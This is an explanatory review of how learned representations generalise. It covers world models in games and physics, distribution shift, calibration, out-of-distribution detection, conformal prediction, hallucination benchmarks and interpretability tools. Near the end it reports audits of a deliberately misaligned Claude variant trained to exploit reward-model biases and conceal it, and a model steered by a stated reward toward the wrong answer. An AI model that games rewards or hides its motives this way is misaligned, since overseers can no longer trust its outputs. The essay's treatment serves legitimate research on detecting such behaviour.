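
The pretrained models' top predictions were always legal moves for the walker and were legal about 90 percent of the time in Othello. But pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer better at treating equivalent games alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

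The pretrained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. This fits the training objective. Two boards with the same legal moves can lead to different games, but a transformer receives every move played so far at each step, so it can work out what is legal each time without reconstructing the board.

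The planets' state consists of continuous quantities, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of the test that measures how well the prediction for one input can be inferred from that for another. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets whose labels were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

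The test shows how a model generalises after fine-tuning, which isn't quite the same as what it represents. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could fail to use a structure that the model has, and probes can read Othello boards from models of this kind, though the results depend on how the researchers label the squares. Still, how a model handles a new task is what matters to someone who wants to build on it. Across the Othello models, higher test scores went with better performance on new tasks that depended on the board, such as predicting which player had more pieces.

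### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the input channel. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The embeddings of neighbouring intervals started out as unrelated as those of distant ones, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published model, a linear probe on the embeddings explained only 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates. A model that represents positions inaccurately will also get distances wrong, and Newton's law depends on distance.

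They then built three assumptions into a transformer, using simplified data with one planet per system and the same sun throughout:

- Space is continuous. The model received coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.
- Predictions should survive small errors. The researchers added noise to the past positions during training. Without it, errors accumulated when the model continued an orbit by itself, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
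- The future depends only on the immediate past. The model received just the last two positions instead of up to 100.

The third assumption comes from the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

where $r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. In the simulation, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, gravity moves a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 per step. A model with only two positions has to account for this pull to predict well. A model with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve.

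Linear probes supported this explanation. The table shows the share of variation they explained.

| Positions the model receives | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A transformer can learn to represent the force, but only after researchers build in the assumption that two positions are enough. This assumption is more general than Newton's law, but it is still knowledge about physics. It would be wrong for a system whose behavior depends on more of its past, such as a material that changes shape depending on how someone bent it last week.

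The result also doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues showed that probes can read the force, but didn't test whether the model would use it in a new task. Because the sun's mass never changed, the force depended only on the planet's current position, which made it easier to represent than in the original experiment.

The model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two, probably because fitting a whole curve averages out noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach. Every planet in the data does follow an ellipse, but the two approaches would differ if a heavy object passed through the solar system and pulled a planet off its path. Someone who knows the force law could add the new force, while the ellipse would no longer apply. Nothing like this happened in the training data, so being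 able to handle it could not lower a model's loss.

Accurate prediction therefore shows that a model has captured enough to tell apart the futures that occur in its data, but several different representations of the world may do that equally well. When models share a structure, that is evidence that it comes from something they have in common, which could be the world, the way people record it, or the design of the networks. Neither accurate prediction nor shared structure shows that a model would correctly predict what happens to the planet when the heavy object arrives.

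## What happens when inputs differ from the training data, and can failure be foreseen?

A heavy object that pulls a planet off its ellipse is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The probability of meeting an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

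Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes. The examples are for the imaginary lesion classifier.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(y \mid x)$ | The clinic buys a camera that takes darker photographs |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each class is | $P(x \mid y)$ | A cancer clinic's classifier moves to a family doctor, who sees fewer malignant lesions |
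| Concept shift | The relation between input and answer | Possibly everything else | Pathologists adopt a stricter definition of malignancy |

A new clinic may bring all three at once. Shortcuts fail when only part of the input changes its relation to the answer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this case by splitting $x$ into a part whose distribution within each class stays the same and a part whose distribution within each class changes. The lesion's outline would belong to the stable part and the ruler to the unstable one. Researchers call it semantic shift when an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. For example, a classifier that can answer only "benign" or "malignant" cannot correctly label a photograph of a tattoo.

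### How a good test becomes a poor one

Suppose a blood test detects 90 percent of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity). If 500 of 1,000 people tested are ill, it gives 450 correct positives and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of its positives are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it gives 9 correct positives and 99 false ones, so about 8 percent of its positives are correct. The test is the same in both cases, and so is its overall accuracy of 90 percent.

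Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill} \mid +)}{P(\text{well} \mid +)} = \frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. Someone who knows how common the disease is in the new setting can therefore correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray data, the pneumonia rate was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai and 1.0 percent in Indiana. If ill patients' X-rays looked the same in both places, and so did healthy patients' X-rays, an image with a 90 percent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have about a 15 percent chance in Indiana.

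The correction works only for pure label shift. A smaller share of people are ill in a screening programme than in a hospital, but their cases are also milder. If the test misses more of these milder cases, its sensitivity falls, and adjusting for the new prevalence alone no longer gives the right probability.

### When accuracy carries over

Models that do better on familiar data often do better on new data as well. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Miller, Taori and others, *Accuracy on the line*, which reported a strong correlation between performance on the two. Every model could still lose 20 points on new data while their ranking stays much the same. A benchmark of familiar data would then help someone choose a model but overstate how well it will do on new data.

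This pattern is plausible when the features that make a model better on familiar data also help on new data. It fails when the model's advantage comes from a link that weakens or reverses in new data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) discusses a standard example in which the colour of a digit strongly predicts its label in two sets of images but has the opposite relation to it in a third. On every familiar test, a model that relies on colour can beat one that relies on shape and still fail on the third set, like the classifier that relied on the birds' backgrounds.

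The standard training methods in that paper stayed highly accurate where the usual colour link held but did poorly where it reversed. Adding training data with a weaker link in the usual direction left a wide gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, while adding data with a reversed link narrowed it considerably. More data helped here only if it included the kind of variation the model would later encounter.

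### How CLIP came to look robust

For years, image classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs did badly on sketches, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. CLIP did much better. When researchers plot ordinary classifiers' accuracy on such images against their accuracy on photographs, the points fall roughly on a line. A model's height above that line, called its effective robustness, measures how much better it does than ordinary models with the same accuracy on photographs. For example, if ordinary models with 70 percent accuracy on photographs usually get 40 percent on sketches, a model that gets 70 percent on photographs and 60 percent on sketches has an effective robustness of 20 percentage points.

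CLIP differed from ImageNet classifiers in its objective, its use of language, and the number and kinds of its training images. Finding which of these differences explain its robustness requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early results. Fang and others (2022) attributed the robustness to the distribution of the training images, rather than their number, the contrastive objective or the language supervision. Later work suggested that detailed captions contribute too.

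Fang's result has two possible explanations. CLIP might have learned features from varied photographs that also work for drawings, or its training set might have contained drawings. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But a training set with no near-copy of a test sketch of a violin can still contain thousands of other sketches.

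To test the second possibility, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images, as natural, ambiguous or renditions. Renditions are depictions with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches and paintings. They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers, which they then applied to whole datasets. They set a strict threshold, at which 98 percent of the validation images classified as renditions were correctly classified, so the figures in the middle column are lower bounds.

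| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.40% | 1.18% |
| LAION-200M | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M without near-copies of test images | 6.40% | 11.83% |

The set without near-copies therefore still had millions of renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as natural, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. A shortage of photographs is unlikely to explain this, because the training set was about 45 times the size of ImageNet. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style came from having trained on that style.

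Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training CLIP on one kind of image still gave it some ability on the other, and that training on mixtures of the two gave intermediate effective robustness on each. In several test sets, including ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions, at least 5 percent of the images belonged to the opposite kind, which probably inflated earlier scores.

More recent work gives architecture a larger role. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a recurrent architecture, and trained on the CC12M dataset. On ImageNet-O, one of the five ImageNet variants tested, both versions of the new model beat a CLIP model that was trained on a dataset 167 times as large and scored 42.3 percent. The paper concludes that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. Averaged over all five variants, however, the best version scored 35.2 percent, only 2.0 points above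 the best transformer trained on the same data. The result also concerns the amount of data, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the kinds of images matter.

### Confidence

A classifier's probabilities could warn of failure if they were calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Suppose a blood test reports a 90 percent chance of illness after each positive result, and this figure is accurate when half the people tested are ill. The same test will be badly overconfident when only 1 percent are ill.

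A model's confidence can also stop matching its accuracy as training continues. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared saved copies of a model from different points in training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so it is low when a model gives high probabilities to the right answers. On familiar data, copies with lower perplexity scored better, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities, which the paper attributes to rising confidence.

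For example, suppose one model always answers two-choice questions with 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time. Its average loss is 0.50. Another is always 99 percent confident and right 85 percent of the time, so its average loss is 0.70. The second model is more accurate, but its loss is higher because it is so confident when it is wrong. A test on familiar data would not reveal this problem, because the model might be right 99 percent of the time there and its loss would be only 0.06.

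Other methods use a classifier's outputs to estimate its accuracy on new inputs without labels. *ALSA* (2025) uses patterns in the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Its average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset, while each competing method exceeded that on at least one. Its estimates were good even for corrupted images on which the classifier's actual accuracy had fallen by more than 30 points.

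No method that estimates a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled inputs alone can work under every shift. Two clinics could have identical photographs but define malignancy differently, so that the same classifier is right 90 percent of the time in one and 50 percent in the other. A method that uses only the photographs would give both clinics the same estimate, which would be at least 20 points off for one of them. Detecting that kind of change requires new labels.

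### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A second kind of warning signal is a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that a person can check them. Many detectors work from the representation $h = f(x)$. A common one measures the Mahalanobis distance from $h$ to the nearest class average:

$$d(h) = \min_c\ (h - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely examples spread around their class averages. Dividing by this spread gives more weight to differences in directions where familiar examples vary little.

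If a familiar input and an unfamiliar one have the same representation $h$, then $d$ and every other score computed from $h$ are the same for both. This is another case of the data processing inequality. If training with random colours has removed all colour information from an encoder's representations, a detector built on it will score a blue tomato the same as an ordinary one. The representations may also lack any other information that did not help the encoder meet its training objective.

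In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed dogs to a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

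To find out how much of the problem lies in the representation, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has. The classifier still made mistakes on difficult sets with all four ImageNet networks tested. With the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

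Even when the representation captures the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the detector has to use the right parts of the representation to find it. When the researchers kept only the principal components that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar images, the detector's AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so no one can choose the right components without knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

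Detectors based on confidence can also confuse uncertainty about which label to choose with unfamiliarity. A network may be unsure how to label an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, because several labels are correct. Detectors could barely distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, with an AUC of about 0.6. They also mistook many unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

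Li and colleagues found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, its detectors accepted more than 92 percent of the examples from two other datasets, QNLI and SNLI. QNLI poses a different task. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples is a fault only if BART gets them wrong.

The researchers tried several remedies:

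- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved most detection scores, but cost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes.
- Adding an "anything else" class helped only with things that resembled its examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers could flag bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
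- Combining many plausible versions of a network measures doubt about its parameters. This doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although strange inputs remain just as possible.

Modelling the inputs directly and flagging improbable ones does not necessarily avoid these problems, because an accurate model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than an inaccurate one. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives the points −2 and 2 the same probability, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUC is 0.86. A bad model centred far to the left of 0 gives lower probabilities to points further right, and its AUC is 0.92. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar data are like, and a model of the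 familiar data contains no information about that.

More accurate classifiers aren't reliably better at detecting inputs that differ from their training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that detection improved with ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19 percent, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. Above that level, detection declined very slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). These are averages over many detection methods, and results depended strongly on how each method interacted with the way the network had been trained.

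Detecting unfamiliar inputs may also be the wrong goal, because a model can classify them correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a classifier for radar images and measured what share of new images looked familiar in each version's representation. If unfamiliarity caused the errors, versions with a higher share should have been more accurate. The correlation between this share and accuracy was statistically significant for only one of the test datasets, where it was between 0.30 and 0.36. Li and colleagues similarly argue that users often want a model to handle a blurry image or one from a different hospital, not merely to flag it.

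### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead of a warning. It turns any classifier's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a target of 10 percent errors, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that worse predictions have higher scores.
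3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a lesion with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.15 for a harmless mole, the set contains the two cancers.

The 90th score is the right one because the new case makes 100 cases in all. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It is at or below the threshold when it takes one of the first 90, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 90 percent (ties can only raise this). For $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

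$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument never assumes that the model is accurate or calibrated. A poor model simply returns larger sets.

The 90 percent is an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the long-run rate for any one threshold will typically be within about 3 points of 90. The 90 percent is also an average over new cases, so the rate in one group can be much lower, as Octadion and colleagues found for waterbirds on land.

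The guarantee lapses under shift because the new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the order. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 82 percent of malignant lesions and 98 percent of benign ones. When the two are equally common, the average is 90 percent. At a specialist clinic where 90 percent of lesions are malignant, it falls to

$$0.9 \times 82 + 0.1 \times 98 = 83.6\ \text{percent}$$

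The error rate has risen from 10 to more than 16 percent with the same model and threshold. Separate thresholds for malignant and benign lesions would prevent this, because each class would have its own 90 percent guarantee however common it was. They wouldn't help if malignant lesions looked different at the new clinic. For covariate shift, users can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, but the exact guarantee depends on knowing how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed.

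The size of the prediction sets does not reliably reveal failure either. The sets grow when a model is unsure about strange inputs, and someone may notice. But a model that is confidently wrong returns a single wrong label, so its set is the same size as one for an easy case it gets right.

### How often language models guess

Another possible warning signal is a chatbot declining to answer an unfamiliar question. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

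According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 50 percent means that half of the model's failures were wrong answers, not that half of its answers were wrong. The benchmark also has a net score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for incorrect ones and doesn't count the rest. The table combines figures from the company's evaluation page and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the company doesn't state a share, it is calculated from the net score, taken as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

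| Model and reasoning effort | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | About 57% |

OpenAI's newest models have similarly high rates. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

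Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it fails less often. It gets 21 more questions in 100 right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 7 more wrong. Fable is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

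Scoring rules can encourage guessing. If a test counts only correct answers, a model gets no credit for declining to answer, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right raises its expected score. If the test instead uses a net score, subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Training that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones would likewise encourage a model to guess.

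Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they are defined differently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and changed it to 2 percent within hours. Artificial Analysis gave the same model a rate of 50 percent. The questions probably differed, but a different denominator alone could produce a gap this large. If a model answered 96 percent of questions correctly, got 2 percent wrong and declined 2 percent, its wrong answers would be 2 percent of all questions but 50 percent of those it didn't answer correctly.

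Models might also have seen the questions during training. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the old public questions in October, along with those that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. The company then compared 86 models' scores on the new version's public and private questions. The scores correlated at 0.991, and the public ones were 0.2 points lower on average, though memorisation should have made them higher. But if the public questions first appeared with the new version, the models could not have trained on them, and the comparison mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. It would be better evidence of a leak if public scores later rose relative to private ones.

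The company describes its rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but the calculation counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. A model can learn a common error in its training text as firmly as it learns a fact. A question about that error would resemble the training data and the model's confidence would be high, so these signals probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

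## What can interpretability methods establish about a representation?

A model's answers and confidence may not reveal that it has learned a common error or relies on a shortcut. Researchers can use interpretability methods to look for evidence in the model's activations instead. Different methods support different claims, and each is prone to a different kind of mistake.

| Method | What a good result supports | Typical error |
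|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations contain information about a feature | The probe picks up something that accompanies the feature |
| Similarity analysis | Two systems treat the same inputs as alike | A few strong features hide the rest |
| Sparse autoencoder | Certain directions are worth testing | A direction mixes features, or has a misleading name |
| Intervention | The output depends on this part of the activations | The change is too strong, or a backup hides its effect |
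| Data attribution | Certain training examples contributed | Other examples would have had the same effect |

### Is the information there?

If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Only the probe's score on new inputs is therefore evidence of what the layer represents, and that score can also be misleading if the label correlates with something else in the data.

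Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a model's activations reveal why it gave an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. It also answered each question without the hint, which showed whether the hint had changed its answer. The hints that changed answers always pointed to wrong options, while the comparison hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. Someone who knew the correct answers could therefore identify the influential hints with an AUC of 0.82 without any information about the model. Denamganaï also scored the cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, where knowing the correct answers does no better than chance. In these cases, a linear probe on the activations could still detect whether the hint had caused the answer.

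### Strong features can hide important ones

Similarity analysis compares whole representations, so its results depend heavily on the features that account for the most variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns to the network that computes one easy and one hard feature perfectly. The easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5 percent.

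A short calculation shows what this does to a comparison. Let $e$ be 1 if two inputs differ in the easy feature and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the same for the hard feature. If we ignore the rest of the variance, the squared distance between the two representations is proportional to

$$d^2 = 10\,e + f$$

The squared distance is proportional to $e$ in a network that computes only the easy feature, and to $f$ in one that computes only the hard feature. If the two features are independent, the squared distances in the network that computes both have a correlation of $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$ with those in the easy-only network. Their correlation with those in the hard-only network is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$, although the network that computes both computes the hard feature just as reliably.

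Trained networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not even look very similar to each other, because there are several ways to compute it. Principal component analysis has the same bias toward the easy feature.

A different measure doesn't easily solve the problem. Cosine similarity produced similar biases, and giving every direction equal weight would amplify noise. Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data that stay encrypted. The computation is perfectly systematic, but the numbers at each step are unreadable without the key. So a system can use a feature without representing it in any form that a simple analysis would find. This encryption is too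 slow for many practical uses, and similar efficiency limits may push neural networks towards simpler formats.

### Finding candidate features

Probes can find only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no such list. They rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a dictionary of directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

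Here $b$ is a constant vector, $f_i \ge 0$ is how active direction $i$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly activity is penalized. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few directions. A person or a language model then names each direction based on the inputs that activate it most.

Correlations in the data can produce misleading directions. Suppose the lesion classifier represents dark colour and rulers along two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and the two nearly always appear together. Rebuilding the activation with separate directions takes $1 + 1 = 2$ units of activity, while a single diagonal direction rebuilds the same activation with $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The loss therefore favours a "dark lesion with a ruler" feature, even if the classifier treats colour and rulers separately.

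Naming the directions is another source of error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that researchers judge a name by how well it predicts when the direction is active. This test can't distinguish a name for what the direction does from a name for something correlated with it, which may stop predicting well when the data change.

Sparse autoencoders do not reliably beat simpler tools. In a 2025 progress update on negative results, Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so by the data processing inequality the features can't contain more information about harm than the activations do. At best, they can make that information easier to use.

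The directions are therefore hypotheses. Vetter and colleagues picked out directions as plausible causes of misalignment, but most did not cause it when added to the activations.

### Does the model use it?

To find out whether a model uses a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations or add more of it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

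where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. They then check whether the output changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, this prediction would probably have failed. The features came from a second model trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts, but the answer came from Claude itself.

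An intervention can miss a feature that matters. If either of two parts of a network can produce the answer alone, switching off one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that that part plays no role. A very strong intervention can override every other influence and make one of several mechanisms look like the only one. Intervening with a random vector of the same size is a useful control because it shows how much any disturbance of that strength would change the output.

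Interventions also don't correct the bias towards strong features, because researchers usually choose which features to test using probes, principal components or clustering. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their small network, this check would soon show that the easy feature doesn't explain one of the two outputs, but nobody has a complete list of what a chatbot does.

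### Where did it come from?

Data attribution estimates which training examples produced a behaviour. One gradient step on a training example $z$ changes the loss on a test input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $x$. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives an estimate of each example's contribution.

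An estimate of a training example's influence doesn't show what would have happened without that example. If a mistake appears 1,000 times in the training text, each copy may be assigned a thousandth of the influence, and deleting any one of them would make no noticeable difference. A model can also learn the same thing indirectly from other data. For example, the months still formed a circle after researchers erased every co-occurrence count between two months. The decisive test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

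### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The researchers run text through the original model and record its activation vector $h$ for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
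2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The vector $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description and returns a vector $\hat h$.
4. Before the main training, both copies go through a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
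5. In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to a better reconstruction more likely, using the reward $r = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Ordinary gradient descent improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The researchers measured the share of the variance in activations that the reconstruction explains. A system that always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

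The reward depends only on $\hat h$, so a description can earn it without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in English. To check for hidden codes, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

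The reward is also biased towards strong features. Describing a property that accounts for half of the variance can raise the score by up to 0.5, while describing one that accounts for 5 percent can raise it by at most 0.05, no matter how much the model's answer depends on that property.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions well before the model started writing in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. This discovery makes the explanation likely, but only retraining without those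 examples would confirm that they caused the problem.

The researchers also tried to steer the model by editing the descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense.

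In another test, the model had to name an odd number, but its instructions said even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't include the answer it produced.

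Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

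Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Both kinds of autoencoder were trained only on general text that did not contain the invented documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from those documents. Some of what it wrote may therefore have come from its own parameters rather than the activation it was given. That hardly matters to an auditor looking for the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

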